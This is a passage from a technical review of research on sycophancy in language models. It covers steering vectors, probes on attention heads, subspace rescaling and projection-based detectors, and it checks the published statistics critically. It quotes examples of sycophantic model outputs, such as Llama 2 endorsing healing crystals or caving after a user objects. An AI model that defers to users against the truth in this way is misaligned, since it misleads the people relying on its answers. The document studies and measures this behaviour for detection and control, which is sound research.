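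Adding and subtracting the vector also both moved the sycophancy score toward 0.5, the value for a model that is indifferent between the two letters. An intervention that only made the model less decisive would do the same. Subtracting the vector lowered the score by about twice as much as adding it, which suggests that direction had some effect. But none of these averages fell below 0.5, so on this test the vector made the models less inclined to side with the user without making them prefer the other answer.

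The first version of the paper contained a hint of this problem. *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions* (Panickssery, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), a forum post that Alex Turner wrote for the group, plotted results for a range of coefficients. A commenter noticed that when the prompt contained sycophantic examples, the smaller model's sycophancy began to fall once the coefficient passed about 0.5. Averages may also hide individual questions that moved the wrong way, a possibility that later studies of steering reliability examined.

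### From answer letters to free text

Panickssery and colleagues also let the models answer in their own words, because a vector built from the letters A and B would have little practical use if it changed only the choice of letters. GPT-4 graded the sycophancy of each answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average score was 0.26 with the vector subtracted, 0.58 without it and 1.26 with it added. The paper gives the scale as 1 to 10, which cannot produce averages below 1, but the instructions to GPT-4 in its appendix use a scale of 0 to 10.

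In free text, the vector worked in both directions, roughly halving or doubling the average score. But every average was in about the bottom eighth of the 0-to-10 scale. An average of 1.26 could mean that most answers were slightly sycophantic, or that about one in eight scored 10 and the rest 0. In either case, the unsteered model scored near 0, so there was little sycophancy to remove.

In the first version of the paper, Claude 2 judged whether each answer was sycophantic, yes or no. It rated 1% of the answers sycophantic with the vector subtracted, 8% without it and 22% with it added. In a separate multiple-choice test, the same unsteered model assigned an average probability of about 80% to the answer that agreed with the user. Turner's post attributes the gap to the choice of questions. The multiple-choice test measured whether the model would agree with a user's opinions, while the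 free-text questions were more obviously about sycophancy. One free-text question asked whether it is a good idea to pretend to like a friend's dress to make her feel good.

A model can say yes to that question without deferring to anyone, because it approves of white lies, as many people do. The judges' instructions also covered more than deference. Claude 2 had to decide whether an answer put being "agreeable and nice" ahead of being truthful, and GPT-4's instructions mixed matching the user's beliefs with a general wish to sound good. Neither judge saw what the model would have said to a user with the opposite view, so neither could check whether the user's view had changed the answer.

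The transfer from letters to free text is still a substantial result. Without steering toward sycophancy, Llama 2 normally adds that it has no personal beliefs. With the vector added, it told a believer in healing crystals that the crystals absorb energy and balance the body's energy fields. With the vector subtracted, it said that no scientific evidence supports these claims. A vector that carried only the difference between "A" and "B", or a habit specific to multiple-choice questions, would not be expected to change how the model wrote about crystals.

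### Effects on knowledge and truthfulness

If a vector contained only sycophancy, subtracting it should not lower a model's performance on an ordinary exam, where there is no user to please. Panickssery and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.63 to 0.58 when they subtracted the sycophancy vector. They describe the effect of CAA on capabilities as minimal, and a drop of 0.05 is small for most purposes, but it is larger than the gain in truthfulness from the same kind of steering.

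They tested truthfulness on TruthfulQA again, this time with two options per question and the letters in random order. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with steering at layer 14, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.62 with the vector subtracted, 0.60 without it and 0.57 with it added. In the smaller model, subtracting the vector raised the probability by 0.01 and adding it lowered the probability by 0.05. The directions of these changes match Panickssery's hypothesis from the forum posts, but the paper calls the effect small and recommends more investigation.

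The breakdown by topic makes the support look weaker. Subtracting the vector from the larger model raised the score in 19 of the 32 categories, lowered it in 8 and left it unchanged in 5. The largest gain was on misinformation, from 0.73 to 0.84. The score stayed at 0.60 in the "misconceptions" category, where one would expect an effect on popular falsehoods to appear. On religion, it fell from 0.72 to 0.66. Some categories may contain only a few questions, so a difference in any one category is weak evidence. But a strong common direction for opinion sycophancy and untruthfulness would probably have produced a more regular pattern.

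### Comparison with prompts and fine-tuning

A steering vector's success is weaker evidence that its direction has a special role if prompting or ordinary training can produce the same effect. In the first version of the paper, Panickssery and colleagues compared CAA with few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains examples of the desired behaviour. The examples raised sycophancy more than the vector did but lowered it less. When the prompt already contained non-sycophantic examples, steering reduced sycophancy further.

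Readers of Turner's post objected that the prompts were a weak baseline. The "non-sycophantic" examples seemed to make the larger model more sycophantic than having no examples. One reader pointed out that a lack of sycophancy is hard to spot in an answer, so the model may not infer what the examples have in common, and proposed simply instructing it not to be sycophantic. One of the researchers accepted the criticism and added that every condition had included an instruction to be "helpful, honest and concise". The final version compared CAA with explicit instructions instead, such as "You think for yourself and are always truthful."

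The dispute over fine-tuning was longer. After the second forum post, Turner had praised the reduction in sycophancy as greater than Meta's training had achieved. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, replied that Meta had probably not tried to reduce it, and that training directly against obvious sycophancy would eliminate it. To compare the two methods, the group trained the 7-billion-parameter chat model on the questions they had used to build the vector, either toward the sycophantic answer letters or against them. They then added or subtracted the vector in the trained models.

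The table gives results for coefficients of −1, 0 and +1, in that order. The free-text percentages come from the first version, with Claude 2 as judge and steering at layer 15. The probabilities come from the final version, with steering at layer 13.

| Training | Free-text answers rated sycophantic | Probability of the sycophantic letter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1%, 8%, 22% | 0.54, 0.69, 0.62 |
| Toward sycophancy | 6%, 12.5%, 32.5% | 0.47, 0.48, 0.48 |
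| Against sycophancy | 2%, 2%, 10% | 0.33, 0.29, 0.32 |

In free text, adding the vector raised sycophancy more than training did, and the two together raised it most. Turner's explanation was that the model learns almost nothing more from a question once training has pushed the probability of the sycophantic letter close to 1, but the activations after the two letters still differ, so the vector can carry information that training on the letters doesn't use. A commenter suggested that fine-tuning might recover some of the vector's advantage by giving more weight to answers to which the model assigns low probability.

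The free-text results can't show whether fine-tuning or steering reduces sycophancy more, because both brought it close to zero. Training against sycophancy lowered the rate to 2%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 1%. Turner maintained that he had predicted only that the benefits of the two methods would add up, and offered to repeat the test on harder questions. Greenblatt also thought it was unnatural to train on answer letters and test on free text, and expected fine-tuning to do better with more suitable data.

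Fine-tuning has a much clearer advantage in the multiple-choice results. Training against sycophancy lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer's letter from 0.69 to 0.29, while subtracting the vector alone lowered it only to 0.54. After that training, subtracting the vector raised the probability slightly, to 0.33.

Training toward sycophancy is harder to interpret because it failed in the final version. The first version reported 95% accuracy on held-out questions after training in either direction. In the final appendices, training against sycophancy reached 90%, but training toward it reached only 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two letters. The trained model was less likely to choose the sycophantic letter than the untrained one, so we can learn little from a comparison with it about how well fine-tuning can increase sycophancy.

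### Transfer between layers and models

The vectors that Panickssery and colleagues extracted from neighbouring layers pointed in similar directions. The similarity declined as the layers got further apart, but more slowly in the second half of the model. They also added the layer 15 vector at other layers. It worked at nearby layers, and at some earlier layers it worked better than at layer 15. They concluded that the direction is a general representation of sycophancy and isn't specific to one layer.

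The residual stream may account for part of this, because a vector added at layer 12 is still in the total at layer 15, along with whatever the layers between have computed from it. The same vector is also usually larger relative to the existing activations at an earlier layer. Transfer to an earlier layer is therefore weaker evidence of a common representation than transfer to a later one.

The researchers made a more demanding comparison between the base model and the chat model, which is the base model after Meta's instruction and feedback training. If the sycophancy direction already existed in the base model and training only made the model use it more, a vector from one model should steer the other. The two models' vectors became less similar in later layers, except for a rise in similarity between layers 7 and 15. In the first version of the paper, the researchers also used each model's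 vector to steer the other. This had a slight effect, but they called the size of the change insignificant.

So no single vector worked well in both models, even though the models were closely related and had similar vectors in the middle layers. The layers where steering worked best were among those where the vectors stayed similar, and the researchers suggested that layers less altered by training might be easier to steer. This could easily be a coincidence, since they compared only one pair of models.

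### Reading the direction without steering

Panickssery first tried to read sycophancy from activations mostly by plotting them. For *Understanding and visualizing sycophancy datasets*, she took 500 questions with an answer letter attached and plotted the activations at the letter with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep near neighbours together. Sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers formed clearer clusters in the chat model than in the base model. In the base model, answers to the same questions separated better when the options were two statements than when they were "Agree" and "Disagree".

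She took the clearer clusters as evidence that sycophancy is a stronger component of the chat model's representations. That may be right, but she attached the answer letters herself, so the plots show only that the chat model distinguishes more sharply between text that sides with the user and text that doesn't, not that it sides with users more often.

Panickssery and colleagues also scored each token of an ordinary answer by taking the dot product of its activation with the vector, which is closer to detection. In one example, a user says that they are passionate about astrology and asks whether the stars dictate our destiny. Llama 2 replies that it must respectfully point out the scientific consensus, and the tokens in that part of the reply have negative scores. More generally, they found that the scores matched intuition about how much of a behaviour each token showed. They based this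 on looking at coloured text, and did not use a set of labelled answers or report an AUROC.

The steering results can't fill that gap, because steering and detection depend on different quantities. The researchers changed nothing but the activations, so the vector did cause the changes in the answers. Suppose, for simplicity, that the log-odds of agreeing with the user are w · h, where h is the activation and w is a list of weights. Adding αv changes them by

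α(w · v),

whatever h was beforehand. Steering therefore works whenever w · v isn't zero. Detection works only if h · v already differs between the answers to be told apart.

A vector can steer a model away from sycophancy and still fail to detect it. Suppose the log-odds of agreement are the dot product of an activation with w = (1, 1), and the steering vector is v = (1, 0). A sycophantic answer at (2, 3) has log-odds of 5, and an honest correction at (2, −3) has log-odds of −1. Adding −6v to the sycophantic answer lowers its log-odds to −1, so steering turns agreement into disagreement. But both answers had a projection of 2 onto v before steering, so the projection score can't distinguish them.

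On the contrast pairs used to build it, a mean-difference vector must separate the two classes at least on average, because their average projections differ by exactly the length of the vector. That difference may not persist when the model writes freely, but the astrology example gives some reason to think it does, at least between agreement and disagreement.

The correction's negative score is not evidence that the score can identify deference, because a direction for plain agreement would also score the correction negatively. A better test would be to score a model's sincere agreement with a user who doubts astrology. Panickssery and colleagues didn't report scores for such answers, and Vennemeyer and colleagues later wrote that earlier steering and probing work had left it unclear whether sycophantic and genuine agreement come from the same feature.

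## Steering newer models at different points in the network

Panickssery and colleagues chose a layer by steering at every layer and keeping the one where answers changed most. An approach that takes less compute would be to train probes on recorded activations, find where they detect sycophancy most accurately, and steer there. Genadi and colleagues tried this with two small open models, Google's Gemma-3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Their probes detected sycophancy almost perfectly from the residual stream, but steering there with the probe's direction achieved little. Steering selected attention heads worked much better in Llama and possibly a little better in Gemma.

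### Probes on layers and attention heads

The experiment used factual sycophancy of the "Are you sure?" kind. The model answered a TruthfulQA question in its own words, the user objected without giving a reason, and the model answered again. GPT-4o graded both answers. Gemma went from a correct answer to an incorrect one on 21% of the questions and kept a correct answer on 31%. It corrected a wrong answer on 11% and stayed wrong on 36%. The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that became incorrect, so for Gemma it is 21/(21 + 31), or about 40%.

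Genadi and colleagues trained separate linear probes on each layer's residual stream, each layer's MLP and each attention head. In Gemma, accuracy peaked at 99.6% in the residual stream at layer 15, and at 97.3% in the MLPs around layer 10. Probes on only a small group of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, had high accuracy. In the preprint, they claimed that sycophancy is most "linearly separable" in the heads. In the version published in March 2026, they changed this to "linearly accessible", which fits their results better, since sycophancy was almost perfectly separable in the residual stream.

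### The words available to the probes

Genadi and colleagues don't say which token's activations the probes use, but their example of the two classes suggests that the token is in the model's reply to the user's objection, where the dialogues differ. In both dialogues the user asks whether the T-Rex lived closer in time to the Stegosaurus or to humans, the model correctly says humans, and the user objects in the same words. The sycophantic reply then begins "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", and the other begins "I understand your doubt, but actually".

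The two texts and their activations are identical until the second reply begins, so no probe could tell them apart before then. If the rest of the data resembles this example, the probes must have read tokens in the second reply, after the model had begun to apologise or stand firm. A classifier that only detected apologies might then do nearly as well, and Genadi and colleagues report no text baseline that would rule this out. Probe accuracy was already high in the early layers, which also suggests that the wording helped the probes, because a few layers are enough to detect an apology.

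The steered answers complicate this explanation. When Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma's attention heads on the dinosaur question, the model still told the user they were "absolutely correct" to question it and apologised, but then repeated its correct answer. In another example, it apologised and then correctly said that iron maidens were largely a 19th-century invention. If the head directions measured only apology, subtracting them should have removed the apology first. These are only a few examples, and steering made one answer worse. The steered model said that most Greek and Roman statues were left whitish, although the originals were painted.

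### Steering with the probe directions

Genadi and colleagues steered the model by shifting activations in the direction of the probe's weights. When steering attention heads, they ranked all heads by probe accuracy and steered the top ones together, choosing the number of heads and the steering strength by grid search. Their baselines were random directions and a system prompt telling the model to stay truthful and not to "blindly adhere or agree" with incorrect statements. The table's figures are percentages.

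| Intervention | Gemma: sycophancy rate | Gemma: second answers correct | Llama: sycophancy rate | Llama: second answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 42.6 | 51.7 | 37.2 |
| System prompt | 40.7 | 48.1 | 37.5 | 48.2 |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 39.0 |
| Random direction, MLP | 42.6 | 45.1 | 44.7 | 42.0 |
| Probe direction, heads | 34.4 | 53.6 | 25.0 | 49.3 |
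| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 39.8 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 46.9 | 44.2 | 39.0 |

The residual stream had the most accurate probe, but steering there barely changed Gemma's sycophancy rate. Llama's rate fell from 51.7% to 44.2%, but steering along random directions in the attention heads and MLPs lowered it by about as much. The table doesn't include a random direction for the residual stream, so the results don't show whether the probe's direction contributed to Llama's drop.

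Steering the heads halved Llama's rate, to 25.0%. A random direction in the heads accounts for 9 points of the 26.7-point drop, leaving about 18 for the probe's direction. Gemma's result is much less certain. The percentages match a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that size is right, Gemma gave up 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama's figures would be 44 of 85 and 21 of 84, which is very unlikely to be chance. If the grid search used the same questions as the final test, the results for steering the heads are somewhat too favourable.

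Gemma's second answers nonetheless improved by 11 points. Multiplying the accuracy of the first answers by the sycophancy rate shows why. Steering the heads raised the share of questions on which Gemma kept a correct answer from about 31% to 36%, and the share on which it corrected a wrong one from 11.5% to nearly 18%. More than half of the improvement came from corrections, which don't involve resisting the user. Llama behaved more as one would expect when steered along a deference direction. It kept a correct answer on 38% of questions, up from 25%, and its corrections fell slightly, from 12% to 11%.

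In Llama, the system prompt achieved over half of steering's reduction in sycophancy and nearly matched the steered model's accuracy on second answers, partly because it also improved first answers. In Gemma, it improved both first and second answers but did not change the sycophancy rate.

Steering the heads may also have worked better because it intervened in more places, while the residual intervention changed one layer at a time. But intervening in more places does not always help. When Genadi and colleagues steered one MLP layer in Llama, second-answer accuracy rose from 37.2% to 41.5%, but with four layers it fell to 36.0% and first-answer accuracy fell by 10 points. Some of the output became nonsense, such as "Einstein, but Einstein...".

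Some residual-stream directions do reduce Llama's sycophancy, at least when applied over several layers, so the result doesn't mean that the residual stream is a bad place to intervene. In Llama, a head's output passes through a fixed matrix and is then added to the residual stream. Adding a constant vector to the head's output therefore also adds a constant vector to the residual stream, usually in a different direction from the residual probe's. The residual probe didn't find the directions that reduce sycophancy, even though it could classify the answers almost perfectly.

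Genadi and colleagues also applied the best head settings from TruthfulQA to subsets of MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions.

| Model and test | No steering | System prompt | Random direction, heads | Probe direction, heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MMLU | 52.0 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 44.4 |
| Gemma, ARC | 52.4 | 53.8 | 52.6 | 51.5 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.9 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 58.8 |
| Llama, ARC | 53.4 | 49.6 | 51.8 | 46.7 |

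Steering lowered all four sycophancy rates, but Gemma's fell by less than 1 point on ARC, and the system prompt worked slightly better than steering for Llama on MMLU. Steering reduced Llama's rate by 26.7 points on TruthfulQA, but only by between 5 and 7 points on ARC and MMLU. The head directions carry over to other factual questions but lose much of their effect.

### What the attention heads respond to

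To find out why steering the heads worked, Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 heads in Gemma whose probes were most accurate with the 32 whose probes were least accurate. They measured where each head directed its attention while the model was apologising and giving its second answer. The heads with accurate probes concentrated on the end of the dialogue, particularly the user's objection and the model's apology, while the others spread their attention more evenly.

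Genadi and colleagues suggest that these heads carry the user's doubt into the second answer, and that steering makes the model rely more on its first answer. Another explanation is possible because they selected the heads by probe accuracy. A head that attends to the apology includes information about it in its output, which a probe can easily detect. This selection method would therefore favour heads that attend to the apology, whether or not they influence the model's decision to give in.

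Steering also cannot directly change which tokens a steered head attends to, because it alters the head's output after the head has computed its attention, though it could change the attention of heads in later layers. A more direct test of the proposed mechanism would be to block the selected heads from attending to the objection and count how many answers still flip.

Genadi and colleagues also compared the sycophancy direction with a "truthful" direction from earlier work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained probes on attention heads to distinguish true from false answers. In Gemma, steering toward truth made both the first and second answers more accurate but did little to stop the model from changing correct answers. The directions for sycophancy and truth had an average cosine similarity of −0.22, and about a third of the 32 most accurate heads were the same for both. Genadi and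 colleagues conclude that factual accuracy and resistance to deference depend on related but distinct mechanisms.

A cosine of −0.22 is small, but it is larger in magnitude than chance would usually produce, since unrelated directions in a few hundred dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.1 of zero. A negative value is also expected, because every sycophantic answer in the data is false. The probes' direction therefore probably partly represents falsehood, though truth and sycophancy are far from being opposite ends of one direction.

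Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that different directions need not mean different mechanisms, because the same attention heads can write different directions for different tasks. He ranked heads in 12 open models by how strongly their outputs differed between prompts where the user asserted something false and prompts where the user asserted something true. He then ranked them again using true and false statements with no user opinion. The median overlap between the two sets of top heads was 67%. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. At 70 billion parameters, removing the shared heads no longer had a reliable effect, which Pandey attributes to redundancy.

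Pandey took activations at the last token of the prompt, so apologies in the model's response could not have affected his sycophancy direction. But the direction contrasts users who are wrong with users who are right, regardless of how the model responds, and it appears to carry information that the user has made an error. Removing it from Gemma-2-27B raised the model's agreement with false claims from 10.5% to 100%, the opposite of what the name "sycophancy direction" suggests. Genadi and colleagues contrasted giving in with standing firm after the same objection, so the two studies could easily find different directions even if the same attention heads were involved.

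### Rescaling a subspace instead of adding a vector

Chen and colleagues looked for a better way to steer the residual stream. A useful control should steadily increase sycophancy as it is strengthened in one direction and steadily reduce it in the other. They found that adding a mean-difference vector often did not have this effect in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Similarly, adding the vector had failed to raise Llama 2's multiple-choice sycophancy score.

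Gemma's sycophancy rate did not rise steadily with the steering coefficient. On claims about language-processing tasks, the rate was 61.0% without steering. A coefficient of 80, which should have raised the rate, lowered it to 51.7%. A coefficient of 120 raised it to 86.6%, but at 180 it was only 64.6%. On maths problems, coefficients of 180 and −180 both gave a rate of 18.6%. More than a third of the answers at those extremes matched neither the user's suggestion nor the model's original answer, so the rate was low partly because the model had stopped answering normally.

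Their alternative, PCA-guided activation scaling (PAS), uses the subspace described earlier, whose components capture how individual contrast pairs vary around their average sycophantic-minus-honest difference μ. At each token, PAS subtracts μ from the activation h and splits the result into a part s inside the subspace and a part r outside it:

h − μ = s + r.

It then rescales the two parts and adds μ back:

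h′ = μ + β²s + βr.

A β of 1 leaves the activation unchanged. Values above 1, up to 1.8, should make the model more honest, and values below 1, down to 0.5, should make it more sycophantic. For example, ignoring μ, if s has length 4 and r has length 6, a β of 1.5 changes these lengths to 9 and 9, and a β of 0.5 changes them to 1 and 3. The subspace's weight relative to the rest of the activation therefore rises with β.

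Chen and colleagues describe this as rescaling an activation without moving it toward either kind of answer. As written, however, their formula also contains a plain addition. Expanding it gives

h′ = β²hₛ + βhᵣ − (β² − 1)μₛ − (β − 1)μᵣ,

where the subscripts mark the parts inside and outside the subspace. Since μ is the CAA vector, any β above 1 subtracts a multiple of that vector as well as rescaling the activation. At β = 1.5 the multiple is 1.25 inside the subspace and 0.5 outside it. The length of μ determines how much this contributes to the effect.

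Chen and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and dataset. The table gives the average largest change from the unsteered model, in percentage points, and the average Spearman correlation between the setting and the honesty rate. Spearman correlation compares rankings, and is 1 if honesty rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step.

| Method | Honesty raised | Honesty lowered | Sycophancy lowered | Sycophancy raised | Spearman correlation |
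|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 8.2 | 15.5 | 13.2 | 11.4 | −0.12 |
| Examples in the prompt | 11.7 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 5.0 | 0.46 |
| PAS | 13.5 | 18.0 | 15.4 | 14.5 | 0.92 |

PAS's main advantage is its consistency. Its average change was 15.4 points, compared with the 8.7 that Chen and colleagues report across all the baselines, but CAA alone averaged about 12. For reducing sycophancy, PAS was only 2.2 points ahead of CAA. Differences this small mean little, because Qwen's unsteered sycophancy rate on the maths problems differs by more than that between the CAA results (29.0%) and the tests of PAS's components (35.5%).

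Chen and colleagues also misread CAA's correlation, treating a negative value as a sign that steering often has the opposite of its intended effect. But a positive CAA coefficient is supposed to raise sycophancy, so honesty should fall as the coefficient rises, and a perfect score would be −1. The correlation recalculated from their full results is about −0.13, which confirms that they didn't reverse the sign. For Gemma on the feedback dataset it is about −0.79, so CAA mostly worked as intended there. The average is close to zero because steering had the opposite effect in three of the nine combinations. Chen and colleagues are therefore right that CAA was unreliable, but it did not generally have the opposite of its intended effect.

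The steadiness of PAS depends heavily on its settings. The correlation was 0.92 when the subspace part was scaled by β². With the other settings unchanged, it fell to 0.32 with an exponent of 1.5 and to 0.14 with an exponent of 2.5. This sensitivity would be surprising if the subspace simply represented sycophancy. Chen and colleagues don't describe using a separate set of questions to choose the exponent, so the value of 2 may be partly fitted to the test data.

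They also didn't try scaling the whole activation equally or using a random subspace of the same size. Equal scaling could plausibly affect sycophancy because it makes everything computed so far larger relative to what the remaining layers add. Pandey cites earlier work in which late layers override the model's own answer in favour of the user's. Equal scaling with a β above 1 would weaken such an override, even without a subspace specific to sycophancy.

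The words associated with the components only modestly support the intended interpretation. In Qwen, one end of the leading components corresponds to words such as "indeed", "correct" and "sure", which fit agreement. In Llama, the corresponding words include "alone" and "only", and in Gemma they include many fragments of computer code.

PAS also had some success with free-form answers, even though its subspace came from multiple-choice questions. In one test, Qwen's honesty rate rose from 57.9% to 87.0% between the lowest and highest settings. Each test had only 30 examples per model. These figures are also listed under one benchmark in the main text and a different one in the appendix.

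### From probe accuracy to causal control

High probe accuracy shows that a component contains information that separates the labelled examples at the token where the probe reads, but not that the model uses that information to choose its answer. Suppose an activation has two numbers, where one indicates whether the reply opens with an apology and the other determines whether the model gives in. If the first averages 3 for sycophantic answers and −3 for honest ones, with a standard deviation of 1, a probe can classify almost 99.9% of the answers from that number alone, but changing that number would never change whether the model gives in.

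The effect of steering may fade in later layers even when it targets something the model uses. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering with a probe's weights at a single layer changed the activation there, but the effect disappeared after a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Steering over a range of layers did change the output. That experiment involved concepts such as happiness, but the same fading could explain why single-layer steering of the residual stream did so little in Genadi and colleagues' study.

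Genadi and colleagues also tried a more powerful, non-linear probe. It found a strong sycophancy signal in more of Gemma's heads, but steering with it was less effective than steering with the linear probe. They took the steering direction from the probe's final layer, whose weights apply to the probe's own internal values. Those weights form a vector of the right length to add to the model's activations, but it has no particular meaning as a direction there. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about non-linear probes in general, and about whether better detection brings better control.

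On other tasks, the best layers for reading and steering sometimes coincide. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that the best layers for steering three multimodal models lay between 48% and 74% of the way through each model, while the best layers for probing were at 29%, 81% and 100%. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports mixed results for speech models. For sex and gender in Whisper, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.004. For age in HuBERT, it was 0.64, and the best layers for probing and steering were adjacent.

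Chen and colleagues had more favourable results for sycophancy, where readability was a useful guide to choosing layers. They chose the layers where the subspace best separated their contrast pairs, and moving PAS to layer 23 reduced its average correlation from 0.92 to 0.18. But they measured readability on the same 200 pairs they had used to find the subspace, and they didn't steer at every layer, so a less readable layer might have worked even better.

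A better predictor of steering success may be whether the model's later layers can use the information. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested this by applying a model's final word-prediction matrix to activations at earlier layers, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. The better these early predictions reflected a concept, the better steering tended to work, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 concept families. In a separate demonstration on two models, steering at the layer the measure recommended redirected the text, while steering at the middle layer had no effect. Whether the measure works for sycophancy is an open question, because a model can agree with a user in many different words.

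The residual-stream probe could still be useful as a detector, because a score can predict an answer without influencing it. Its 99.6% accuracy would be valuable if it held for sycophantic replies without an apology, or at a token before the reply begins, but Genadi and colleagues don't report testing either.

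## Classifying answers by projection

A researcher can use projection scores to detect sycophancy by setting a threshold and classifying every answer that scores above it as sycophantic. Most published sycophancy detectors use a trained probe instead of a mean-difference vector, but the procedure is the same because a probe's weights also define a direction.

### From a score to a flag

The researcher divides labelled answers into three sets. The first is for computing the direction, and the second is for choosing the best combination of layer, token and threshold. The researcher uses the third only at the end, to test the detector on answers that played no part in building it. All sentences from one conversation should go into the same set. Otherwise, a detector that only recognises the conversation can appear to recognise sycophancy.

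Suppose four sycophantic answers score 3.1, 2.6, 1.9 and 0.8, and four honest answers score 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.0. A threshold of 1.5 catches three of the four sycophantic answers and flags no honest ones. A threshold of 0.6 catches all four but also flags one honest answer. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the fraction of sycophantic-honest pairs in which the sycophantic answer scores higher, which here is 15/16, or about 0.94.

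The old threshold can fail on new material even when the AUROC there is good. If users write more warmly in the new material and every score rises by 1, the AUROC is still 0.94, but the threshold of 1.5 now flags the honest answer that used to score 1.2.

Genadi and colleagues report their probes' accuracy on validation data. If they also used those figures to choose the best layer, the 99.6% accuracy for that layer is probably slightly too high, because the best of many noisy results is partly due to chance.

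### Before, during and after the answer

An activation depends only on the model's weights and the text so far, so a projection gives someone who already has that text only the result of the model's processing. How useful this is depends on when the researcher measures the projection.

If a score at the last token of the prompt predicts sycophancy, the model was already inclined to agree before it started writing. Buchan and Pandey both took activations at about this point, as does the monitoring method proposed with persona vectors. Scores taken while the model is writing can show at which sentence agreement became likely, which was the reason to score Llama 2's astrology answer token by token. The finished text doesn't directly show the model's initial inclination or when agreement became likely.

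A projection can reveal less once the answer is complete. If the label depends only on what the answer says, such as whether it endorses the user's claim, the finished text already determines the label. A projection may reproduce that label with less work than a human reader, but it can't be more accurate than a careful one. It could add information if the label recorded what the model would have said to another user, because the text doesn't determine that.

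The user's wording can also help early readings predict sycophancy. If emotional messages produce more sycophancy, a classifier given only the prompt can predict some of it without using any activations.

### How much the words give away

The usual check is a text baseline, which is a classifier trained on the same labels using only the text. A common one, TF-IDF with logistic regression, counts the words in each text, gives more weight to words that occur in few texts, and ignores word order.

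Baez and colleagues took the activation at the token that ends the model's turn, so their probes could draw on the whole answer. For each kind of sycophancy in each model, they used 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples, labelled by GPT-5. A human annotator agreed with GPT-5 on 88 of 100 sampled examples. Before labelling, the researchers had GPT-5-mini cut each response down to the part that best showed whether the model had given in. This removed irrelevant text, but it probably also made the class easier to identify from the wording.

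The table compares the AUROC of their probes with that of the word-count baseline.

| Model | Kind of sycophancy | Probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.84 |

In Gemma, the probes add almost nothing to word counting. In Llama, they do better by 0.08 on opinions, but word counting ignores word order, and a classifier that used it might close the gap. These results don't prove that the probes rely on vocabulary, since two methods can reach the same labels in different ways, but they make an AUROC of 0.98 on finished answers poor evidence of a hidden state that isn't apparent from the words.

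### Graded rewrites and sparse features

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) report the highest accuracies on new subject matter in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*. They argue that a sycophantic text and a non-sycophantic one differ in too many ways to isolate the relevant features, and that a feature is more likely to be relevant if it rises steadily as the text becomes more sycophantic.

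Llama 3.1 8B first answered the opinion questions of Perez and colleagues under an instruction to be balanced. This reply is level 0. The model then rewrote its reply three times to be more sycophantic, each time starting from its latest version, and three times in the opposite direction. This gives seven versions of each reply, from −3 to +3.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Theirs came from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and worked at layer 19 of 32, the only layer for which Goodfire had released one. It has 65,536 features, of which about 91 are active on an average input. If ā(ℓ) is a feature's average activation at level ℓ, they kept the features for which

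ā(0) ≤ ā(+1) ≤ ā(+2) ≤ ā(+3),

along with those that rise in the same way from 0 to −3. The filter is looser than it sounds. Four unrelated averages fall into ascending order one time in 24, and a feature that is never active passes automatically.

The detector is a linear classifier that uses the surviving features to label replies as level −3 ("rejection"), level 0 ("neutral") or level +3 ("sycophancy"). Bohacek and colleagues trained it on the original questions and also tested it on three new domains: music culture, policy outside the United States, and office life. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score about 33. SVM stands for support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier.

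| Method | Original questions | Non-US policy | Office | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 53.9 | 62.2 | 60.3 | 85.3 |
| The same judge with examples | 54.8 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 86.8 |
| All features, logistic regression | 98.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| All features, SVM | 90.0 | 88.3 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| Filtered features, logistic regression | 96.7 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Filtered features, SVM | 98.3 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

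The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% on the original questions, or 63.9% with examples.

Bohacek and colleagues conclude that the filter makes the detector generalise. They compare the best classifier using all features with the best one using filtered features. With all features, logistic regression falls from 98.3% to between 90.0% and 96.7% in the new domains, while the SVM on filtered features stays at 98.3% or above. They don't state the size of the test sets, but each new domain has 20 scenarios, and three levels of each would make 60 replies. That size fits every probe accuracy in the table and would mean that 98.3% is 59 correct out of 60.

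Over the three new domains together, the filtered SVM would then have made 2 mistakes in 180 and the unfiltered logistic regression 14, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. With logistic regression in both cases, the filtered version would have made 8 mistakes and the unfiltered version 14, which could easily be due to chance. The filter clearly helped the SVM, but there is only weak evidence that it helped logistic regression.

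### What the rewrites have in common

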